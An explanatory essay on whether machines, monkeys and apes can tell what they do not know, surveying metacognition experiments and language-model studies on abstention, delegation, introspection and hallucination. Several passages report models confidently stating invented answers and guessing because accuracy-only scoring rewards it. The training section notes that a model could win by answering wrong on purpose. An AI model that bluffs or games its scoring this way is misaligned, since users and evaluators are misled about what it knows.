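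Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Calibration and discrimination are two ways to compare confidence with actual results, and they can disagree. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One way to measure discrimination is to take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

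Suppose a system answers ten questions, is 80% confident each time and gets eight right. It is perfectly calibrated. But it is exactly as confident in its two mistakes as in its eight successes, so it can't tell them apart. Two other systems may get the same eight questions right, on a test that does not allow blanks:

| System | Confidence in the eight right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
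|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 50% |
| B | 100% | 0% | Yes | 100% |
| C | 60% | 50% | No | 100% |

System A does no better at spotting its mistakes than someone tossing a coin. System C is badly underconfident, yet it is far more useful to anyone who wants it to admit ignorance. With the rule "answer only if confidence is above 55%", C answers eight questions, all correctly, and declines the other two. No such rule helps A, which will answer all ten questions or none of them. (In practice ten questions are too few to establish calibration. A system that is right only 60% of the time in the long run will get exactly eight out of ten about one time in eight.)

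For the claim that machines can't notice gaps in their knowledge, the relevant measure is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is well calibrated but has no idea which days will be wet. Comparing systems also requires allowing for their skill at the task itself. Liu and colleagues explain that psychologists calculate one score, d′, for how well somebody performs the task and another, meta-d′, for how well their confidence discriminates. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how well they monitor themselves for a given level of skill.

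### Opt-out tests

A system that says "I don't know" may not know what it doesn't know, since a single line of code can print those words whatever the question. People's reports about themselves are not very reliable either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. People's sense of how well they have memorised something can also come from mere familiarity.

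Smith (2009) observes that people who feel uncertain put off answering, or look for help or information. Animals can do both without words. Psychologists can't ask animals whether they know something, so they have designed tests in which an animal earns more food if it acts on its own ignorance.

Discover's *monkeys show they know what they know* describes how J. David Smith's team trained two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys on a video game. The monkeys saw a series of images, then a single image, and had to answer "there", "not there" or "don't know" to indicate whether it had been in the series. The team concluded that monkeys can evaluate what they know before they decide how to answer. But the monkeys could see the test image when they chose "don't know". A monkey might have learned from experience that certain images often led to wrong answers and chosen "don't know" for those, without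 consulting its memory of the series.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, removed this possibility by making the monkeys decide before the test pictures appeared whether to take a memory test. Each monkey saw a picture and waited. On some trials it could then take the test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining earned a less attractive one.

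Researchers can tell whether a monkey's choices to accept or decline tests depend on its memory, without relying on self-report, by comparing its accuracy on compulsory tests with its accuracy on the tests it accepts. A monkey that remembers half the pictures and otherwise guesses among four will be right on 62.5% of compulsory tests. If it declines tests at random, it will have the same accuracy on those it accepts, but if it declines whenever it doesn't remember the picture, it will be right on all of them.

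*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that Hampton's monkeys remembered less after longer delays and declined tests at long delays, but still did well on the tests they chose to take. One of the two monkeys met all of Hampton's criteria for knowing when it remembered, and the other met all but one. Two animals are a small sample, but other teams have repeated the finding. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that in later experiments monkeys also tended to decline when there had been no picture to remember, which is hard to explain as a habit of avoiding long waits.

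Kornell, Son and Terrace tested the judgement after the answer instead of before it. Their monkeys saw six pictures, tried to find one of them in a set of nine, and then bet on whether they had chosen correctly. A high bet brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while a low bet always brought a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong, which shows discrimination in the sense defined above without requiring a verbal report.

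### Looking before choosing

Another kind of test lets the animal seek the missing information instead of giving it the option to decline. At the Yerkes Regional Primate Research Center, an experimenter hid a piece of orange in one of two tubes in front of three chimpanzees and three orangutans. Sometimes the ape could watch, and sometimes a screen blocked its view. It could then touch one tube and received whatever was inside. An ape had to bend down to see into the tubes, which made looking easy to record. An ape that merely liked looking into tubes would look as often when it had seen the food go in as when it had not.

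The apes looked more often when they had not seen it. A second experiment used eleven chimpanzees and three tubes, and a third gave a similar game with stickers to twelve children aged between 27 and 32 months. Both groups again looked more when the screen had blocked their view, and looking paid off:

| Hidden from view | Right after looking | Right without looking | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
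| Apes, two tubes | 82.9% | 45.1% | 50% |
| Chimpanzees, three tubes | 81.6% | 45.8% | 33.3% |
| Children, three tubes | 97.3% | 30.2% | 33.3% |

However, three of the eleven chimpanzees never looked when the food had been put in behind the screen. The others kept looking in half of the trials where they saw the food at the first look. Once they had seen two empty tubes, the food had to be in the third and the entropy was 0, yet they chose the third tube without checking it in only 13.9% of such trials. They were much better at acting on their ignorance than at drawing conclusions from what they had already learned. The same individual can be good at the third ability on the ladder and unreliable at the fourth.

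### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals behave this way but thinks that none of it requires an animal to think about its own mind. He has argued that a monkey's beliefs come in different strengths, which are enough to explain its choices. Suppose the favourite food is worth 10 and the consolation food 5. If the monkey's memory of the picture makes success seem 90% likely, the test is worth 9 and the monkey takes it. If success seems only 30% likely, the test is worth 3 and the monkey declines. The monkey needs only an estimate of how likely it is to get the food, not a thought like "I have forgotten".

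Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, apply this to both kinds of test, explaining opting out as an estimate of risk and searching as the effect of a motivation like curiosity, which directs a question at the world. On their account, an ape that bends down to look is asking where the food is, not whether it knows. This fits the answer to Meno rather well, because the ape can divide up the possibilities for where the food is without representing itself.

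The replies to Carruthers vary in strength. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested whether monkeys could apply the skill in conditions they had not trained on. They could, which is strong evidence that they had not merely learned to avoid particular kinds of trial. But this does not answer Carruthers, because a weak memory makes success less likely in the new task too.

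A better reply is that when two plans are almost equally attractive, differences in strength do not explain why an animal should stop and gather information instead of following whichever is slightly ahead. Carruthers therefore proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that, when the competition is too close, holds back the leading plan and starts a search. His critics answered that such a mechanism judges the animal's own decision process and intervenes in it, which is what they had meant by metacognition. Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition must involve representing one's own beliefs as beliefs, and suggests that the Greek prefix "meta" makes that assumption tempting. Hampton (2019), by contrast, maintains that some of the monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

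Behaviour alone may not settle whether a machine knows that it does not know. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside a network exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could report tampering reliably without the network representing its own state as a state. For introspection in a strong sense, they require that the report depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and that the system represent those states as its own. They add that progress in research on animals required evidence from brains as well as from behaviour.

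Carruthers's argument gives little support to sceptics about machines. He accepts that monkeys decline tests they would fail and that apes look when they haven't seen the food, but he argues that they don't need sophisticated self-knowledge to do so. If he is right, a machine doesn't need it either. A sceptic can still coherently insist that noticing a gap in one's knowledge means having a thought about one's own mind, but that would leave open whether monkeys, or the two-year-olds with the stickers, have ever noticed one.

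### What a proof of "never" would need

A proof that no machine can ever notice a gap in its knowledge would have to define a machine, a gap and noticing, and it would depend mostly on the definition of noticing. That definition would have to exclude a postcode reader that sends an envelope to a human sorter when its reading of the postcode is uncertain, and it would have to do so for some reason other than that the device is a machine.

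Mathematicians have proved many limits on what algorithms can do. These proofs typically show that for every algorithm there is some problem on which it fails. A machine with such a limit could still notice nearly all of the gaps in its knowledge, so the sceptic needs a stronger result, that every algorithm fails on every gap.

The best-known limit is the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. It is still easy to write a checker that is never wrong. It runs the other program for up to a million steps. If the program stops, the checker prints "stops". If the program returns to exactly the same state as before, it will loop forever, so the checker prints "never stops". Otherwise, it prints "don't know". Turing's proof shows that any checker that is never wrong must sometimes fail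 to give an answer, but this checker can still report when it has none. People are in the same position. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would ever stop.

A newer result seems to give the sceptic more support. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) considered systems that change step by step according to an unknown rule, as sea ice changes from month to month. An algorithm receives examples of a state and the state that followed it, and must recover numbers that describe how patterns in the system repeat, grow or fade. The researchers proved that, for some broad classes of system, no algorithm gets ever closer to the right answer in every case as its data grow without limit. An algorithm that uses random choices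 can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of doing so. They proved this by constructing adversarial systems that fit the data but make the algorithm fail.

For one of these classes, the difficulty is telling when there are enough data. The University of Cambridge, in its account of the research, gives this as one of the two main reasons machine learning breaks down on complex systems. More computing power won't remove this limit on knowing what one does not know, because the proof covers every kind of computer. But the limit applies to algorithms that have to succeed on the whole class, and Colbrook and colleagues say an algorithm can sometimes work for a single known system.

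They also showed that the limit can be avoided if the system preserves volume as it changes and the algorithm has a bound on how far apart two nearby states can be one step later. A single algorithm then converges on every system in the class and computes how large its error could be. The researchers used such error bounds to identify 17 reliable patterns in satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, where a standard method had produced many spurious ones. Their program could therefore separate its trustworthy results from the rest, even though the same paper proves a limit on recognising one's own ignorance. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the system are true, and people had to supply those assumptions.

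## Whether language models register their own ignorance

Language models often answer questions they don't know the answer to, producing plausible but false statements that researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination alone doesn't show whether the model had no signal of its ignorance or had one and answered anyway, though many users see hallucinations as the best evidence that machines can't tell what they don't know. They would support the sceptic only if the signal were missing. If the model has a signal but doesn't use it properly, instructions or further training might correct the fault.

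A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so it gives a percentage to each option in a question with four numbered options. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that these percentages were well calibrated in large models when the questions were in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions worked fairly well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

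In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced one such signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a set of internal features, active by default, that push the model towards replying that it can't answer. When a question contains a name the model has learned a lot about, features that represent a known answer suppress the default ones, and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it replied that it didn't know. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, it replied that Batkin played chess.

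The same mistake can happen without any interference. A familiar name can switch off the default even when the model knows little else about the person, and the model then invents an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he had not written. Nobody gave the model a list of the names it knew, so the circuit is a learned signal of ignorance, though it can fail when a name is only half familiar.

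### An opt-out test for language models

Psychologists compare a monkey's accuracy on compulsory memory tests with its accuracy on the tests it chooses to take. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design for language models. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and gave each four possible answers.

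In the first phase the model had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and calibrated these probabilities on a separate set of 1,000 questions. In the second phase they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
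| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain in the second. When its confidence was ten percentage points higher, the model was about 12 points less likely to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The researchers also tested other possible influences, such as the question's topic and wording, its general difficulty and how easily Wikipedia could supply the answer. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these.

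The sceptic can point to the last column of the table. GPT-4o abstained on 566 of the 1,000 questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose by only 5.4 points. It got 300 of the remaining 434 right, compared with about 276 if it had abstained at random. Its confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right than its decisions to abstain. On the separate set of questions, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had higher confidence about 90% of the time. If GPT-4o had answered only the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy should have risen far more.

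Part of the explanation is that adding the fifth option changed how the model ranked the four real answers. Its original choice remained the most probable of them in only 82% of cases. The instructions also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Even so, GPT-4o had a good signal of its own ignorance and used it poorly.

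### Changing the signal

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could change. They collected 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a large margin of confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with a small margin. They averaged its internal activity for each group and subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin one. They could then add the difference to the model's activity to raise its confidence, or subtract it to lower its confidence.

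The researchers then gave Gemma 500 other questions. Without interference, it abstained on 28.2% of them. It abstained on 66.5% when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount tested, and on 7.0% when they raised it by the same amount. The questions and instructions stayed the same, so the change must have come from inside the model. A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between the real answers and the option to abstain, and about 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

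The way the researchers sorted the questions weakens this result. They used a margin equal to the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain, so the pattern they extracted partly represents a leaning towards or away from abstaining. That makes it less surprising that adding the pattern changed how often the model abstained. A pattern taken from the first phase, which had no option to abstain, would have been a stricter test. The researchers chose the second phase to change the signal in the setting where the model uses it.

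In the last phase, the researchers told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its own confidence affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the rule closely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though it should have answered under the rule. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of the instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

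The pattern was similar in the two other models they analysed, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, although the four models' abstention rates in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. The results refute the idea that no language model uses a signal of its own uncertainty, but they don't show how well current models use theirs.

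### Handing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) also borrowed from research on animals. It used two games in which a model benefits from acting on what it knows about itself. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

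A model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore adjusted for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as the question's topic and length, and, where he could, for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then used a partial correlation to measure how closely the model's decisions still matched its earlier right and wrong answers, with 0 meaning no remaining match and 1 meaning a perfect match.

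Many of the 17 models passed this test on at least some of the four sets of questions, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, so a model's actual knowledge explained at most about 9% of the variation in its decisions that the visible signs did not. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's probabilities instead of whether it had been right, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. The models' decisions therefore matched their uncertainty more closely than their correctness, as one would expect if uncertainty is an imperfect guide to correctness.

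The models also relied on misleading signs. Several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate, which Ackerman suggests may be a result of their later training. When models kept a question, they changed their original answer nearly 30% of the time. To benefit from delegation, the team has to score higher than either the model or the teammate would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

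Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it first chose. For comparison, Ackerman also told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but even the best changed them only about half as often as they should have.

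Some models might have managed this by choosing more randomly or by picking implausible options. Ackerman checked for both strategies, and neither could explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either set of multiple-choice questions. These models were among the worse ones at delegating, so knowing what one would answer seems to be a different skill from knowing whether the answer would be right.

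### What models say about their confidence

Most users never see a model's probabilities and have to rely on its stated confidence, which can be badly misleading. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers to questions about ordinary facts, true facts that sound unlikely, and plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models were most confident about the plausible inventions. Their stated confidence had a discrimination of 28% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

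This is strong evidence against trusting these models' self-reports, but weaker evidence that they lack a signal of their own ignorance. Reversing a measure that is wrong 70% of the time makes it right 70% of the time, and the entropy of the models' word-by-word probabilities did better, at about 76%. Entropy failed on citations, however, where it was lower for fabricated references than for real ones.

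Language models sometimes state more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the models rated their earlier answers on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict when each of the four models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered contained more information about the ratings and the probabilities than either measure contained about the other. The researchers concluded that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

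Mason and Anand also offer a proof that seems to support the sceptic's claim of impossibility. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about the decay of mitochondria. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. The model receives the same question either way, so it responds with the same probabilities. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion and decline to answer with a probability of at least 90% each, which is impossible because the two can't total more than 100%.

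The proof is valid and limits what a fixed system can know about a world it can't check, but it leaves open whether the system can tell that it doesn't know. It assumes that the model stays the same while the world changes, but a model trained in a world where the study exists may have read it, and its weights would then be different. The same proof applies to a person who answers from memory and can't look anything up. The proof also requires the model to answer whenever an answer exists, even if the model doesn't know it. A model that had never read Yamamoto's study and said so would count as dishonest in the first world.

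### Does this amount to introspection?

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that language models can observe and report their own internal states. Singh and colleagues judge such claims by their two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the model's report could not be worked out from the input alone, and second-order computation requires that the model represent its own state as a state.

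Singh and colleagues re-examined three experiments. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The experimenters sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's internal activity, showed it examples of each group, and asked it to sort new descriptions. It did well, apparently by detecting its own activity. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them together. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the descriptions' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it could have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

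The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between a model's knowledge and what it had just read, such as a passage claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model seemed able to report how strongly it held each belief. But a classifier that saw only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", again matched or beat it. Neither experiment therefore established privileged access.

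The third experiment meets the first condition by design. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought". The models sometimes detected one, and rarely reported one when nothing had been added. Singh and colleagues couldn't alter Claude's activity, so they used open models. They also added a control in which they left the model's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept.

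Lindsey's result also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models often reported an injected thought in the control trials too. When the researchers let them choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, neither could reliably tell the first two apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach a model to make the distinction.

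Plunkett and colleagues reported a positive result that has been described as the most carefully controlled so far. They trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Each customer had a random weight for each of five features, and the training examples contained only the choices. When asked in a fresh session how much each feature mattered, the model gave answers that had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it actually used. It couldn't have worked out the random weights from common sense, and it couldn't see its earlier choices. But it might have stored facts about its preferences during training and recalled them, without observing how it made a decision.

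The critique doesn't re-test the experiments on abstention or delegation, although its conditions apply to them too. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity while keeping the question the same, and its abstention changed, so it was not reacting to the question's wording alone. They accept that their findings don't establish second-order computation. Singh and colleagues would add that an internal state can affect behaviour even if the model has no introspective access to it.

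Noticing a gap in the everyday sense doesn't require introspection this strong, either in a model or in a monkey that declines a memory test. Privileged access still matters in practice, because a model that judges only by how hard a question looks will fail wherever its own knowledge differs from most people's. This happened when models delegated the numerical questions they were good at. The second condition matters for theories of the mind, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't need it.

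### Why models guess

Even if language models have some signal of their own ignorance, they often guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way people score models encourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best strategy is to answer every question. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and a wrong guess loses no points.

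Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one guesses when it doesn't know and the other admits ignorance, the first will score about 70 and the second will score 60. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will prefer the first, although it gives about 30 false answers and the second gives none.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's confidence in an answer is p, its expected score for giving that answer is

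p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so the model should answer. Plain accuracy is the same rule with t set at 0, so the model should answer at any confidence above zero.

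With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, so the guesser in the example scores about 40 (70 − 30) and the model that abstains still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state the threshold t, the confidence an answer requires. GPT-4o followed stated thresholds only loosely, which suggests that developers would also have to train models to follow them.

OpenAI's 2025 post about the paper illustrates how accuracy can mislead. On a test of factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, gave wrong answers to 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

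Scoring doesn't account for every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise when a model first learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Mason and Anand point out that if a supervisor lacks the resources to look up an obscure citation, a false one earns the same reward as a true one, so the reward can't teach the model to tell them apart.

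### Asking to answer and asking to check

Much of the evidence that models fail to notice gaps comes from tests in which researchers ask for an answer without mentioning that there may not be one. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission, using scientific questions made impossible to answer by a fault such as missing information or a false premise. In one, there are 543 club cards, Jake takes 561 of them and puts 111 back, and the model must say how many remain. GPT-4 did the arithmetic and answered 93. When the researchers asked it whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had taken more cards than there were.

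They tried three ways of asking on four older models, and measured how often each model recognised the fault:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint about possible problems | Asked whether the question has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

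The last column probably overstates the models' ability, because every question in the test set was faulty and a model that objected to everything would score 100%. But when asked, GPT-4 could often explain the particular fault, as it did with the cards, which takes more than a habit of objecting. It did not look for faults unless someone asked. In about 35% of the cases the researchers compared by hand, it had gone straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about a quarter, it had answered whatever part of the question could be answered and ignored the rest.

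*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study, found that a single added instruction can greatly reduce claims that a model's reference material does not support. An assistant received reference material and a three-part question, and in most cases the material covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether her degree qualifies for a course, which English score she needs and whether her average is high enough, when the material covers only the first two. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts. When it was told to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover something, the rate fell to 0.

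With the instruction, the rate for the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90% to 6%, but the model also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover. The figures depend somewhat on which model marks the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the responses, including its own. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked the same responses, Haiku's rates were 85% without the instruction and 2% with it.

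The errors that remained after the instruction were harder to spot. The models tended to make the material sound more definite than it was. One package said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model reduced this to "no". Under the stricter marker, 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts still contained an added claim. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases himself and tested only two models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The gaps were also in text the model could see, and comparing a question with a page of text is easier than judging what is stored in billions of weights. The result therefore doesn't show that a one-sentence instruction would stop a model from inventing facts when it answers from memory.

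AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures how well language models abstain from answering. It covers 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Models that developers had trained further to reason step by step were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the versions without that training, although reasoning gives a model time to check itself. They were worse even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. This fits the argument about scoring, because developers usually do this training on problems that have an answer and reward models for finding it.

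### Training for self-knowledge

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) measured self-knowledge in more recent commercial models. The researchers asked each model trivia questions and, in a separate session, asked whether it knew the answer to each one. A model that knows most answers can look self-aware by always saying yes, so the researchers compared how often a model said yes about questions it got right with how often it said yes about questions it got wrong. Their score is 0 when the two rates are equal, about 1 for moderate ability and 2.5 or more when the model's reports are nearly perfect.

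| Model | Questions answered correctly | Score for self-knowledge | Share of its wrong answers where it had said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 0.94 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 0.68 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 0.95 | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the rates that Park and colleagues report. All three models did better than chance, but GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash said they knew the answer to most of the questions they got wrong. Sonnet 4.5 recognised almost half of its errors, but it also said more often than the other two that it didn't know answers it then got right. It said it didn't know the answer to 17.8% of the questions, and it answered about four-fifths of those correctly.

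The researchers then tried to train self-knowledge into small open models. They made copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that did best. If they had rewarded only accurate self-reports, a model could have earned full marks by giving wrong answers on purpose and saying that it didn't know. So they gave 2 points for a right answer with a yes, 1 for any answer with a no, and 0 for a wrong answer with a yes.

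The method worked on all five models in the main comparison. Before training, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 classified 23% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong answers as known, so it barely distinguished between them. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Its score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than any of the commercial models' scores, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

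The model could have learned only which kinds of trivia question tend to be hard. To rule this out, the researchers first taught models a set of invented facts, then trained their self-knowledge on ordinary trivia only. The models became better at reporting which of the invented facts they knew, even though the self-knowledge training had not asked about those facts. The improvement also carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English. Even so, the trained Qwen model still claimed to know the answer to nearly a third of the questions it got wrong.

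## How machines choose what to find out

A system that detects a gap in its knowledge still has to work out what to ask. It could request random facts forever and learn almost nothing useful. In active learning, a type of machine learning, the program chooses which examples or experiments it gets answers to. The idea is much older than today's language models. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) cites research from as early as 1986 on programs that learn by asking questions.

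### Asking where hypotheses disagree

Most methods of active learning repeat four steps:

1. Hold several hypotheses that fit everything known so far.
2. Find a question on which they disagree.
3. Ask it.
4. Drop the hypotheses that the answer rules out, or make them less probable, and start again.

Suppose a factory fills 1,000 numbered bottles, and a filter may break partway through and contaminate every bottle from then on. Testing a bottle destroys it, so the learner must find the first bad bottle in as few tests as possible. The learner starts with 1,001 hypotheses, because the first bad bottle could be any of the 1,000, or the filter might not have broken at all. Testing bottle 500 would distinguish the hypothesis "it broke at bottle 300" from "it broke at bottle 700", because the bottle would be bad under the first and clean under the second. Testing bottle 100 or bottle 900 would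 not, because both hypotheses imply that bottle 100 is clean and bottle 900 is bad.

After the learner tests bottle 500, 501 hypotheses remain if it is clean and 500 if it is bad. Testing the middle of the remaining range roughly halves the number again. Ten tests can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so ten are always enough.

A learner that must pick bottles at random can't be certain until it has tested both the last clean bottle and the first bad one. That takes about 667 tests on average, and about 975 for a 95% chance of being certain. After ten random tests, roughly 170 possibilities would typically remain. Both learners draw the same conclusions from each result, so the difference in the number of tests they need comes entirely from how they choose which bottles to test.

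Choosing which tests to run helps only when one result tells the learner about many hypotheses. If a single bottle is bad and it could be any of them, each test of a clean bottle rules out only that bottle, so a learner that chooses its tests does no better than one that tests at random.

The method also depends on having the right hypotheses. Suppose the filter broke at bottle 200, a worker repaired it at 400, and it broke again at 800. The learner tests bottle 500, finds it clean, searches the later bottles and reports that the trouble began at 800. It never looks for the first bad batch, because none of its hypotheses allows for a repair. The repair is an unknown unknown, and the learner will not discover it by asking the best question about the hypotheses it already has.

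### Expected information gain

Many questions don't split the possibilities in half, so a learner needs a way to compare them. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that asking a question would bring. Measured with entropy, it is

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

where the average weights each possible answer by its probability. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace this measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956.

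*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The shark is assumed to bear live young, as many sharks do. If the four animals are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits.

- "Does it lay eggs?" A yes leaves the penguin and the turtle, and a no leaves the shark and the dolphin. Either way two animals remain, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
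- "Has it gills?" A yes has a probability of 1/4 and leaves only the shark, with an entropy of 0. A no has a probability of 3/4 and leaves three animals, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
- "Can it swim?" All four animals can, so the gain is 0.

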